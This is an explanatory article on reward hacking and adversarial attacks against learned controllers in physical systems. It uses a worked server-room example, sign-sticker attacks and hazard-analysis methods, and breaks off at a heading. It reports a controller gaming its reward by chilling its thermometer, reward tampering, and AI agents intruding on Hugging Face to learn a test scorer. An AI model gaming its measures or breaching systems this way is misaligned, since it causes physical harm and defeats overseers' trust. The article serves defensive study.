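# Reward hacking and adversarial attack in machine-learning components of physical systems

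## Learned components in physical systems and two ways they go wrong

In a physical system, also called a cyber-physical system, software reads sensors and drives machinery. Examples include cars with driver assistance, drones, factory robots, chemical plants and the cooling systems of large buildings. The hardware and software that monitor and control equipment in factories, utilities and buildings are called operational technology. Engineers traditionally wrote the rules for physical systems by hand, but more and more of these systems now contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour came from fitting it to data or to a reward.

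A learned component can fail in all the ways ordinary software does. It can also fail through reward hacking, where it finds a way to score well on its designers' measure without doing the job they intended, or through an adversarial attack, where an outside party deliberately misleads it. In both cases the machine misbehaves while its software runs without an error message, so an operator may not see at first which has happened.

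### The control loop

*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of how physical systems fail and recover, divides such a system into a physical process, sensors that measure it, controllers that choose commands, actuators that carry out the commands, and the networks that connect them. These parts form a loop. In adaptive cruise control, the example used in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025), sensors measure the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. The controller turns those measurements into a command, the engine and brakes carry it out, and the gap between the cars changes. The sensors then measure the new gap, and the cycle repeats.

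The conventional controller uses a model of the vehicles, supplied by engineers, to predict at each step how both cars will move over a short period. The learned version has no such model. It tries actions, observes how the gap changes, and adjusts its behaviour over many rounds of practice. Yusuf and Gaaloul compared eight systems that existed in both forms, including a wind turbine, a chemical reactor and a rocket landing. The learned versions had on average 25.7% more core functional blocks and 20.5% more connections. The sample is small and the number of blocks is a crude measure of difficulty, but the result suggests that replacing a conventional controller with a learned one leaves more to check.

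### Where learning enters

Physical systems most often use learned components for perception. A vision model takes a camera image and outputs a result such as "stop sign, 40 metres ahead", and conventional software acts on it. This technology is already common in consumer cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found documentation of camera-based sign recognition for at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

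A learned component can also choose the control commands, as in the cruise-control example, or plan the task, as when a language model breaks an instruction such as "clear the table" into steps for other controllers to carry out. Some robots combine all these functions in a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements directly.

Industrial plants have mostly kept language models away from the machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with partner agencies from six other countries, sorts uses of AI by their place in the plant. Level 0 holds the sensors and actuators, level 1 the local controllers, and levels 4 and 5 the business networks. Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3,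 for instance to spot a failing pump, while language models typically stay at levels 4 and 5. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions in a plant. Researchers are less cautious, and the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) notes that a shared test environment for liquid cooling now includes controllers built on language models.

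### Policy, reward and simulator

A learned controller usually comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy, the rule that turns observations into actions. In Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), for example, the policy takes the current condition of a data hall and returns a target for the airflow. The training process tries actions, computes a reward, and shifts the policy towards actions that produced higher rewards. The reward is the number that training maximises, and it stands in for what the designers want.

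The best-documented real case resembles the example at the end of this section. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a learned controller to run the chilled-water plants at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, and chose 12 settings. The reward was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes, which on its own is highest when the plant is off. The policy had to keep cooling the buildings because of separate limits, 59 on the actions it could take and 24 on the readings that could follow. The building's own management system also checked each action and could alter it before it reached the equipment. In three-month trials, the learned controller alternated daily with a well-tuned conventional one and saved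 about 9% of the energy at the campus and 13% at the commercial building.

Google's own data centres are a more famous but less certain case. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count them as confirmed reinforcement learning until a public primary source shows that a learned policy, rather than a conventional predictive controller, runs the cooling. But Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, describe their own algorithm as similar to the one in those data centres, which is decent evidence, though not a technical account.

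Trial and error on live equipment is slow, and some errors are expensive. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) trains cooling controllers on episodes that each cover a full year of a building's operation, and running thousands of those on one real building would take thousands of years. Meta's engineers also worried that a policy still learning on the live system could let a data hall overheat. One solution is to let the policy practise on a simulator, a program that imitates the physical process. Another is to learn only from records of past operation, which Zhan (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recommends for industrial control problems where data are scarce and safety is critical. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator and learned from the plant's own data, at a rate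 of about 300 samples a day.

As a result, much of what researchers know about learned control comes from simulation. Of the 28 control studies that Ullah and colleagues examined, 18 tested their controller only in simulation and 5 reached physical hardware or a production facility. The reviewers sorted the studies from their abstracts, and no second person checked the sorting. The exact split may therefore be off, but many papers would have to be misclassified to reverse it.

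### Two failures with separate histories

Reward hacking got its place on the research agenda from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their subject was accidents, by which they meant harmful behaviour that no one intended and that arises from poor design. They listed five problems:

- side effects, where a system does its task and damages something the task description left out;
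- reward hacking, where an easy solution maximises the stated objective and defeats its purpose;
- oversight that is too expensive to apply often;
- exploration during training that does lasting harm;
- conditions in use that differ from those in training.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates reward hacking with an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess. The robot can easily earn that reward by shutting off its camera, without any software malfunction. The paper also cites an older case from automated circuit design, in which a search for a circuit that would keep time produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer.

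Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases have common causes and are not just careless mistakes by individual designers. At least two of the causes they name apply to almost every physical system. A machine can check the state of the world only through imperfect sensors, so its reward depends on their readings. A physical device also has to compute the reward, and a system with enough freedom of action could interfere with that device. They conceded that research on the problem was still mostly theoretical, and that designers of the simple systems of 2016 could often fix a bad reward as they went along.

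Adversarial attacks come from a different literature, on the security of image classifiers. Researchers first found that they could make classifiers give wrong answers by changing digital images by amounts almost too small to see. They then got the same result with altered images that they printed and photographed with a phone, and fooled face recognition with patterned spectacle frames. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) altered a real object, the step that matters most for vehicles. They searched by computer for a pattern of black and white stickers that would make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They used many photographs of the sign, taken from different distances and angles and in different light, so that the pattern would work outdoors. They also shaped the stickers to resemble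 graffiti. The classifier misread the sign in 100% of laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

Those figures are attack success rates, the share of trials in which an attack had the effect the attacker wanted, and they depend heavily on what was attacked. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a classifier that they had built themselves and fully understood. When Wang and colleagues tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models, the attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, method and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. This seems to be partly because the cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it, so an attack has to hide the sign at every moment when the car might detect it. Some sign-recognition functions still failed every time. An attack success rate measured on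 a model alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a whole vehicle, which may be higher or lower.

Research on reward hacking and research on adversarial attacks developed with little contact. Amodei and colleagues set security aside as a separate concern, though they observed that a learned reward model could be vulnerable to the same kind of misleading inputs as an image classifier. A 2019 taxonomy lists both kinds of failure, sorted by whether anyone intended them.

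### Why physical systems raise the stakes

A mistake in a control loop becomes a command that changes the physical process and therefore the next sensor reading, whereas a mistake in a photo-tagging program usually affects only the label. Bulusu gives the example of an attack on a drone. A loudspeaker plays a single tone that makes a part inside the drone's gyroscope resonate, so the gyroscope registers rotation that is not happening. The software that estimates the drone's position uses this reading, the controller corrects for the false movement, and the drone loses stability, even though all the software works as written. Bulusu defines a fault as the wrong signal, an error as the wrong estimate that follows from it, and a failure as the point at which the system breaks a safety or mission requirement. Much of the work of securing a physical system is stopping faults before they become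 failures.

Faults of this kind can occur without an attacker. The temperature sensors in the buildings that Luo and colleagues worked on drifted over the months, and their readings jumped when technicians recalibrated them. A learned controller has to handle both the drift and the jumps, because the readings are its only input.

Physical harm, such as a burnt-out motor or an injured pedestrian, is also hard to reverse, unlike damage to a database, which an administrator can restore from a copy. Amodei and colleagues distinguished systems that only make recommendations to people from systems that act directly, such as machines that control industrial processes, where people may have no chance to correct the harm.

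An attacker who wants to corrupt a company's records normally has to get into its computers, but the sticker attack requires only a printer and physical access to the sign. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that their attacker had no control over the vehicle's systems. False satellite-navigation signals also work from outside, as do laser pulses that create phantom obstacles for a car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light). Bulusu points out that such attacks bypass conventional cyber defences. A firewall, for example, does not check the light entering a camera lens because it inspects only network traffic. Stickers on a stop sign can endanger people without changing any password or file in the car. This is one reason why CISA's guidance defines safety and security separately. Safety concerns physical harm to people and property, while security concerns the confidentiality, integrity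 and availability of information.

Physical conditions can make an attack harder. Distance, viewing angle, weather and printing errors can spoil a pattern that works on a screen, and an attacker on a public road cannot choose the background. Eykholt and colleagues had to design their attack around each of these constraints.

### A server room as a worked example

An invented server room has all the parts of the loop and is simple enough to check by hand. The equipment in it gives off 10 kW of heat, and a learned controller sets how much of that heat a cooling unit removes. The rest escapes through the walls, which leak 1 kW for each degree that the room is above 24 °C, so the room settles at 24 °C plus one degree for every kilowatt the unit does not remove. Temperatures above 30 °C damage the equipment.

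The controller reads a single thermometer. Its reward, calculated once the room's temperature has settled, falls by 1 point for each kilowatt of heat the controller removes, which represents the electricity bill, and by 5 points for each degree the thermometer reads above 24 °C, which represents the risk to the equipment.

Suppose the thermometer is truthful, and write *c* for the heat removed in kilowatts, up to 10. The room settles at 24 + (10 − *c*) degrees, so the score is

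score = −*c* − 5 × (10 − *c*) = 4*c* − 50.

Each additional kilowatt of cooling adds a 1-point penalty but avoids a 5-point penalty, for a net gain of 4 points, until there is no heat left to remove.

| Heat removed | Room temperature | Points lost to cooling | Points lost to temperature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kW | 34 °C | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 4 kW | 30 °C | 4 | 30 | −34 |
| 8 kW | 26 °C | 8 | 10 | −18 |
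| 10 kW | 24 °C | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The best available score is −10, at 10 kW. Cooling harder only uses more power. At 11 kW the temperature penalty is still zero and the score falls to −11. So when the reading is accurate, the policy that maximises the reward is also the one the designers want, and it keeps the room six degrees below the point of damage.

However, the 30 °C limit is not part of the reward. The equipment is safe because the penalty starts well below that limit and is steep enough to outweigh the cost of cooling. Its safety also depends on the reported temperature matching the real one, because the penalty is based on the reported temperature. A controller that could lower the reading without cooling the room could score better than −10.

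## Telling reward hacking from deliberate attack, and listing where each can happen

The thermometer in the server room could read too low either because the controller has learned to lower the reading or because a person has tampered with it. If the controller is responsible, engineers have to change the reward or take away the controller's influence over the thermometer. If a person is responsible, they have to keep people away from the thermometer or stop relying on it alone. Before anything has gone wrong, engineers have to prepare for both possibilities in much the same way, by finding every place where a reading, a command or a file could be wrong and working out how that might happen.

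### Sorting failures by intent

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists accidents and attacks together to give engineers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. It calls a failure intentional if an active adversary is trying to subvert the system, for example to make it misclassify an image or to steal the model. A failure is unintentional if the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

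| Group | Failures |
|---|---|
| Intentional, no access rule broken (7) | altered inputs; poisoned training data; recovery of private features from a model; tests of whether a record was in the training data; theft of a model through queries; reprogramming a model for another task; misleading physical objects |
| Intentional, access rule broken (4) | a model provider that extracts its customer's data; tampering with a model before the user downloads it; a backdoor planted by a provider; exploits of ordinary software bugs |
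| Unintentional (6) | reward hacking; side effects; conditions that differ from those in testing; natural inputs that happen to fool the model; common corruptions such as noise or tilt; testing in unrealistic conditions |

According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the attacker breaks no traditional technical rule about access or authorisation in seven of the eleven attacks they examined. Someone who poisons training data through an open channel, for example, sends data just as a legitimate user would. In one experiment they cite, researchers attacked a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin. Adding malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. The stop-sign stickers are also among the seven. Clean access logs therefore do not rule out an attack.

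Siva Kumar and colleagues list reward hacking first among the unintentional failures. They record whether each attack compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, but for reward hacking and the other unintentional failures they record only "safety of the system". In their entry on unrealistic testing, they repeat an argument that a stop sign knocked down by the wind is a more realistic danger than one altered by an attacker.

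A catalogue can classify failures by intent, but an engineer investigating an overheated server room cannot observe intent, so it also helps to know how each failure comes about.

### Two searches

Reward hacking and adversarial attack both result from a search. Let *P* stand for a policy and *d* for a disturbance from outside, such as a draught on the thermometer or a sticker on a sign. Let *R*(*P*, *d*) be the stated reward, which a program computes from the instruments, and *H*(*P*, *d*) the harm that actually results, including the harm of a job left undone. Training takes ordinary conditions *d*₀ as given and varies the policy:

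find the *P* that maximises *R*(*P*, *d*₀).

An attacker takes the trained policy as given and varies the disturbance:

find the *d* in *D* that maximises *H*(*P*, *d*).

Here *D* is the set of disturbances the attacker can cause. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, limited *D* to stickers that could pass for graffiti. Some attackers want something other than harm, such as a discount or a free parking space, and that goal then replaces *H*.

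The training problem does not include harm, *H*. Reward hacking occurs when the policy with the highest stated reward, *R*, also happens to have a high *H*. The attacker's problem does not include *R*, since an attacker has no reason to care how the controller scores.

Even so, both searches tend to end in places where a measurement and the world part. The server room shows why. With 10 kW of heat to deal with, the best honest score is −10, so a policy that scores higher must have found a condition in which an instrument is wrong. An outsider who can influence only the thermometer is in a similar position, because the trained controller holds the room at 24 °C for as long as the reading is accurate. To do damage, the outsider has to make the reading wrong. (Someone who cuts the power cable needs no such gap, but that is ordinary sabotage, and a hand-written controller is just as exposed to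 it.)

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a statistical reason why optimising an imperfect measure can fail to achieve the designers' goal. The measure may follow the goal closely in ordinary conditions but less closely at the extremes, and heavy optimisation leads to the extremes. If someone compares a thousand settings of a cooling unit and picks the one with the lowest thermometer reading, that reading is probably low partly because of an error in the thermometer. The more settings the person compares, the larger that error is likely to be.

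The searches also have different limits. A policy can act only through its own actuators. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even where misleading inputs could fool a learned reward model, the policy cannot necessarily write those inputs itself. It has to cause them by changing its surroundings. For example, a cooling controller cannot edit the thermometer's output, but it might be able to blow cold air at the thermometer. An attacker might be able to do either.

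A policy training in a simulator can try millions of actions without consequences, while an attacker at a live plant risks discovery with each attempt. The policy normally learns only tricks that increased its reward during training. If the simulated room has no vent near the thermometer, the policy has no chance to learn to use one. An attacker can exploit anything in the real room, including things the simulator left out.

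### The same outcome in the server room

Suppose the engineers also let the controller set the angle of a vent. At one angle, cold air flows over the thermometer and makes it read 7 degrees below the temperature of the room, at almost no cost in power. As before, *c* is the heat removed in kilowatts, so the room settles at 34 − *c* degrees. The thermometer now reads 27 − *c*, which is 3 − *c* degrees above the 24 °C at which the penalty starts. For up to 3 kW of cooling,

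score = −*c* − 5 × (3 − *c*) = 4*c* − 15.

The score rises with each kilowatt of cooling until *c* reaches 3. The temperature penalty is then zero, and further cooling only adds to the electricity bill. The highest-scoring policy therefore points the vent at the thermometer and removes 3 kW, for a score of −3. The room settles at 31 °C, one degree above the equipment's damage threshold.

In a room with no adjustable vent, a controller that learned its job properly adds cooling when the thermometer reads above 24 °C and cuts cooling when it reads below. If an attacker tapes a cold pack beside the thermometer, making it read 7 degrees low, the reading drops from 24 °C to 17 °C. The controller then keeps cutting the cooling until the reading is back at 24 °C. By then the room is at 31 °C and the unit is removing 3 kW of heat.

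| | Heat removed | Reported temperature | True temperature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working as intended | 10 kW | 24 °C | 24 °C | −10 |
| Controller chills its thermometer | 3 kW | 24 °C | 31 °C | −3 |
| Attacker makes the thermometer read 7 degrees low | 3 kW | 24 °C | 31 °C | −3 |

The hack and the attack would produce identical records of temperature, cooling power and reward, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as the position of the vent. The rooms would also respond differently to repairs. Once someone removes the cold pack, the properly trained controller brings its room back to 24 °C. Putting a new thermometer in the same place would not fix the room with the vent, because the controller would chill that one too.

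The right kind of repair for the vent is less obvious. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into cases where the scoring rule is flawed, which usually need a new rule, and cases where the environment is too loosely constrained, which usually need a change to the environment. It describes the boundary as fuzzy, and the vent illustrates this because the engineers could either fasten it in place or compute the reward from a thermometer on the other side of the room.

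### Cases that meet both descriptions

Outsiders have exploited electricity markets without breaking into the software that runs them. In some grids, software sets prices by solving an optimisation problem with known criteria. A company that owns power plants or lines can predict how the software will respond and time its maintenance so that prices move in its favour. Manheim notes that the American energy company Enron did this legally. The market software was not a learned component, but an outsider could study a learned policy's behaviour and exploit it in the same way.

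Manheim's definition of such failures does not require malice, which is sensible from the defender's point of view. A technician might put a cold drink beside the thermometer to quieten a noisy cooling unit. The technician does not want to damage the servers, but the room heats up just as it would if a saboteur had done it. This counts as an attack because the technician deliberately misled the controller.

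Some failures are neither reward hacking nor deliberate attack. Manheim uses the term accidental steering for cases in which several systems change something they share in ways at least one of them did not predict. Each change may be safe alone, but their sum can cross a threshold. In a simple case of runaway interaction, two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Two learned controllers that draw on the same supply of chilled water could fail in a similar way, with no attacker and no loophole in either reward.

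An attacker who shapes training produces a failure that is both things at once. Suppose an intruder changes one number in the server room's reward, so that each degree above 24 °C costs half a point instead of 5. The score becomes

score = −*c* − 0.5 × (10 − *c*) = −5 − 0.5*c*.

The altered reward now penalises each kilowatt of cooling more than it rewards the resulting drop in temperature. The highest-scoring policy therefore removes no heat, and the room settles at 34 °C. The training program has worked correctly and the policy has maximised the reward it received, but the cause was an attack, of a kind Manheim calls goal co-option. Tampering with the simulator could have a similar effect. The intruder may be gone by the time the controller runs in the real room, so closing the security hole will not correct the policy. The engineers have to restore the reward and train the policy again.

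In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, software agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 700 agents took part and that their main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Because the test was not training, the behaviour fits what *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) calls specification gaming during deployment, as distinct from reward hacking during training. For Hugging Face it was also an intrusion by an outside party, though it involved only software.

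Mixed cases are easier to handle by asking separately whether an outside party deliberately caused the behaviour and whether training favoured it because it scored well. In the cold pack case, only an outsider caused the behaviour, so the repair is to block the outsider's access to the thermometer. In the vent case, the behaviour came only from training, so the repair is to change the reward or the room and then retrain. The altered reward case has both causes and needs both repairs.

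### Security problem or safety defect

Organisations usually give security and safety to different teams, so it matters in practice which of them owns reward hacking.

The argument for calling it a safety defect is that there is no adversary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines attacks on a predictive system's integrity or availability as "deliberate interference", which leaves out design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Passwords, network monitoring and software patches would not stop a controller from using a vent it is authorized to use, and a team that treats the hot room as an intrusion may spend days looking for an intruder. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* says that designers can in principle solve this kind of problem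 by improving the reward.

The opposing argument is that an optimiser behaves more like an attacker than like a random fault. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes cases in which "the training signal itself acts as the adversary", such as a software agent extracting the expected answers from the source code of the program that marks its work. The paper puts behaviour that satisfies the letter of a task but violates its purpose in a separate, non-adversarial class. A thermometer that drifts at random is about as likely to read high as low, and it will rarely read low enough to hide a dangerous temperature. A controller that earns reward for low readings will push the reading low whenever it can. Failure rates measured on ordinary thermometers are therefore a poor guide to how often such a controller will hide a dangerous temperature. It is safer to assume that training will find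 any weakness within the policy's reach that increases reward, as security engineers already assume of attackers.

Passwords and patches do not stop reward hacking, but they also do not stop seven of the eleven attacks listed by Siva Kumar and colleagues, because in those seven the attacker breaks no access rule. If stickers on a road sign are a security problem, then reward hacking cannot be ruled out as one just because conventional defences fail to stop it.

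Reward tampering is even closer to a conventional security problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* uses the term for when a policy bypasses or changes the mechanism that computes its reward, instead of exploiting a mistake in it. An insider who did the same to a company's accounts would be committing an integrity violation.

A trained policy with fixed parameters does not change its approach when it meets a new defence, whereas a human attacker may come back with a better idea. The assumptions of security therefore seem right for finding weaknesses in advance, and the methods of safety engineering seem right for repairing a reward hack once it has happened. It is probably most sensible for the security and safety teams to maintain a single list of weak points, with separate plans for responding.

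### Starting from the harm

Safety engineers can draw up such a list using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) explains that STPA treats an accident as a failure to keep a process under control, while older methods look for a chain of broken parts. This suits learned components because, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out, a loss can occur even when every component in the control loop is operating properly. In the room with the vent, for example, neither the thermometer nor the cooling unit is faulty.

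The method has five steps, and the server room is small enough to take through all of them.

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) defines a hazard as a state or set of conditions that may lead to a loss in certain scenarios. The loss here is damaged equipment, and the hazard is a room above 30 °C.
2. Draw the control loop. It runs from the thermometer to the controller, then to the cooling unit and the room, and back to the thermometer.
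3. List the unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would lead to the hazard in some context. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives four situations to check for each command. The controller may fail to give it, give it wrongly, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it up for the wrong duration. In the server room that means no cooling, too little cooling, cooling that starts after the room has already overheated, and cooling that stops too soon.
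4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur. The vent and the cold pack both belong here, as reasons for too little cooling.
5. Turn the results into requirements. The room settles at 34 − *c* degrees, so it stays at or below 30 °C only if the unit removes at least 4 kW.

The requirement in step 5 does not depend on the cause. Both the hacked room and the attacked room remove 3 kW, so both violate it, and a monitor could raise the alarm before anyone knew which failure had occurred. The 4 kW figure is based on equipment that gives off 10 kW, so the engineers would have to recalculate it for any other load.

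A neural network is harder to analyse than this because nobody can inspect its decisions one at a time. Senczyszyn and colleagues adapted the method by dividing the task into phases and testing the whole policy in each phase under disturbances. They tested a simulated delivery drone that had to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. After 20 million steps of training, it got past a single tree in still air in all 20 test flights, but it came closer than the permitted distance, which a count of successful flights would not have shown. The success rate fell to 90% with a cluster of three trees, and wind reduced it further.

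| Wind speed | Flights that got past the obstacle |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded from these results that the drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in training. That seems generous, because the drone failed in one flight out of 20 at 4.5 m/s. Even 20 successes in 20 flights would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of about 14%. The researchers then added training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report whether either helped, so the example is better evidence that the method finds problems than that it fixes them.

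The drone tests also varied the wind in fixed steps, and the method's proposed sensor tests include random noise. An attacker would choose the most harmful disturbance, which may not resemble noise. An extension called STPA-Sec adds deliberate interference to the analysis. According to *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, however, it leaves out security issues that do not affect safety, such as data confidentiality, and gives little guidance on information security. This omission matters indirectly in a server room, because a thief who copies the policy can study it to plan an attack.

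### Adding the people who could interfere

Catalogues of attacks help to fill these gaps. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, capability and knowledge. The goal may be to make the system unavailable, to make it give wrong outputs, or to extract private information. For capabilities, they use six headings written with data sets and online services in mind, and these need some translation for a physical system:

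- Control of training data would mean access to the stored records of the plant, or to the sensors while those records accumulate.
- A limit on labels is a restriction on the attacker, who can add training examples but cannot decide what answer each one carries.
- Control of the model would mean the ability to replace or alter the policy file.
- Control of source code includes the outside software libraries that the training program uses.
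- Control of testing data means influence over the inputs in operation. In the server room, a cold pack is enough.
- Query access means the ability to send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Anyone who can warm the thermometer and listen to the fan has a slow version of it.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings, and grey-box attackers lie between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical and recommend white-box analysis mainly for testing a system against the worst case. For someone securing a physical system, it is most useful to work out how little an attacker would need to know. Using the cold pack, for example, requires no knowledge of machine learning.

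MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems, covers attacks from preparation to damage. Its July 2026 release has 16 tactics, such as reconnaissance, initial access and impact, each with specific techniques. The techniques have maturity labels (feasible, demonstrated or realised), which help a team decide what to deal with first. ATLAS also counts access to the physical environment where a system collects its data as model access, so the list includes visitors to the server room, even those without a password.

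MITRE (2026) now updates the ATLAS catalogue monthly and reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a recent programme of work, part of which expanded coverage of language models and AI agents. ATLAS is therefore a good checklist for the computers and files around a controller. It is probably less complete on vents and thermometers, where the team has to rely more on its own knowledge of the site.

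A large organisation can do this kind of analysis. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft used their taxonomy to change its development process, so that engineers building machine-learning systems can consult a threat model, a written account of possible attacks, before deployment.

### Walking round the loop

The analyst asks the same questions at each point in the control loop. The first two are how much stated reward the policy could gain by influencing that point and whether it has any means of doing so. The others are who else could reach the point, what they would need to know, and what would happen to the room.

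Reward hacking is easier to tell from deliberate attack if we separate the inputs to the policy from the inputs to the reward. The policy uses its inputs whenever the machine runs, but the reward matters only during training, so a false input to the reward does no harm once the policy has stopped learning. The thermometer in the server room supplies inputs to both the policy and the reward.

The table below covers the version of the room with the adjustable vent. The gains are relative to the honest best score of −10.

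| Point in the loop | What the policy could gain | Who else could reach it, and what they need to know | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | 7 points, by using the vent | Anyone in the room; only where the thermometer is | Above 30 °C if it reads more than 6 degrees low |
| Cable or network that carries the reading | Nothing, because it has no means of reaching it | A contractor or intruder; the format of the messages | A false reading of any size |
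| Meter that records the heat removed | 10 points, if it could make the meter read zero | Maintenance staff; how to adjust the meter | Wasted power, or a policy that never cools if the meter reads more than five times too high during training |
| Program that computes the reward | Any score, if it could write to the program | Engineers, or an intruder on the training computer; the reward formula | A policy that never cools, and a room at 34 °C |
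| Training records or simulator | A higher score from any error that favours it | A supplier or an engineer; how the policy learns | A policy that fails in operation, after the culprit has gone |
| Policy file and its updates | Nothing, because it cannot alter its own file | A supplier or an intruder; how to install an update | Any command the cooling unit will accept |
| Cooling unit and vent | A route to the thermometer | Maintenance staff, or anyone who can reach the power switch; nothing about the policy | No cooling, and a room at 34 °C |
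| Heat given off by the equipment | 10 points, if it could switch the equipment off | People who use the servers; nothing about the policy | Lost work, or more heat than the engineers planned for |

The figures come from the reward formula. If the meter reads five times too high, for example, each kilowatt of cooling incurs one 5-point penalty and avoids another. If the error is any larger, the controller scores best by removing no heat. If the controller could switch the servers off, it would have no heat to remove and would score zero, the highest score possible with accurate instruments. The engineers may never have thought of the servers as part of the cooling system, but the table gives them a reason to deny the controller access to that switch.

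*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* suggests also asking, for every hack a team discovers, what the designers left unspecified that made hacking the best response. For the vent, they left out the condition that the air around the thermometer must be typical of the room, probably because it seemed too obvious to write down. Once they write it down, they can test for it, and the same condition also rules out the cold pack.

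The team then has to decide which rows to deal with first. The thermometer is the obvious choice, because the policy can increase its reward by manipulating the reading, and any visitor could interfere with it without special knowledge. The policy file and the reward program come next. Far fewer people can reach them, but a change to either could produce almost any behaviour and would remain after the intruder left. The meter can probably wait, since an attacker would have to make it read more than five times too high during training, and someone would likely notice.

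No such table is complete. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee to find every way in which a loss might occur, and that it relies heavily on experts to divide up the task. The entries also change with the equipment. In the original room, without an adjustable vent, the policy could not influence the thermometer, and that entry would have read "nothing". A new actuator, a relocated sensor or a contractor's remote login can each open a new route, so the team should walk round the loop again after every such change.

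## How a learned controller exploits its reward

In the server room with the adjustable vent, the highest-scoring policy chills the thermometer and lets the equipment overheat. Training reaches that policy in steps, many of which make the controller better at cooling the equipment.

### How training reaches the vent

Researchers call a stated reward a proxy because it stands in for the true reward, which would measure exactly what the designers want. In most systems, nobody can compute the true reward. For the server room, we can treat it as the same formula with the room's real temperature in place of the thermometer reading.

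Suppose that only a narrow range of vent angles sends cold air over the thermometer, and that the vent starts outside that range. As long as it stays outside, the proxy and the true reward are equal, and both rise from −50 to −10 with more cooling, as they did in the room without a vent. An engineer who plotted the score would see steady improvement, and the room really would be getting cooler.

At 10 kW, changing the cooling alone lowers the score, and turning the vent alone has no effect because the reading already carries no penalty. But if the policy happens to turn the vent and cut the cooling to 9 kW in the same trial, its score rises to −9. After that, each kilowatt it cuts adds 1 point to the proxy reward and takes 4 points off the true reward, until the cooling is down to 3 kW.

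| Stage of training | Vent | Heat removed | True temperature | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Into the room | 0 kW | 34 °C | −50 | −50 |
| Partly trained | Into the room | 8 kW | 26 °C | −18 | −18 |
| Best honest policy | Into the room | 10 kW | 24 °C | −10 | −10 |
| Start of the hack | At the thermometer | 9 kW | 25 °C | −9 | −14 |
| Finished hack | At the thermometer | 3 kW | 31 °C | −3 | −38 |

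The proxy rises in every row, so a plot of the score would not show where the improvement ended. The policy might also come across the vent sooner. If it found the right angle while removing only 8 kW, its score would jump from −18 to −8, and it would probably never learn to keep the room at 24 °C.

How soon a policy finds a loophole depends partly on luck and partly on how well it does its job. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot arm earned reward for reaching a target. The researchers deliberately added a loophole, a bonus of 50 points whenever the tip of the arm stayed inside one small region for 15 steps in a row. Random movements were very unlikely to earn the bonus. But once the target happened to lie inside the region, a standard learning algorithm consistently found the loophole, because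 reaching the target also brought the arm into the region. A policy that couldn't reach targets would have had little chance of finding it.

### When a pair of rewards is hackable

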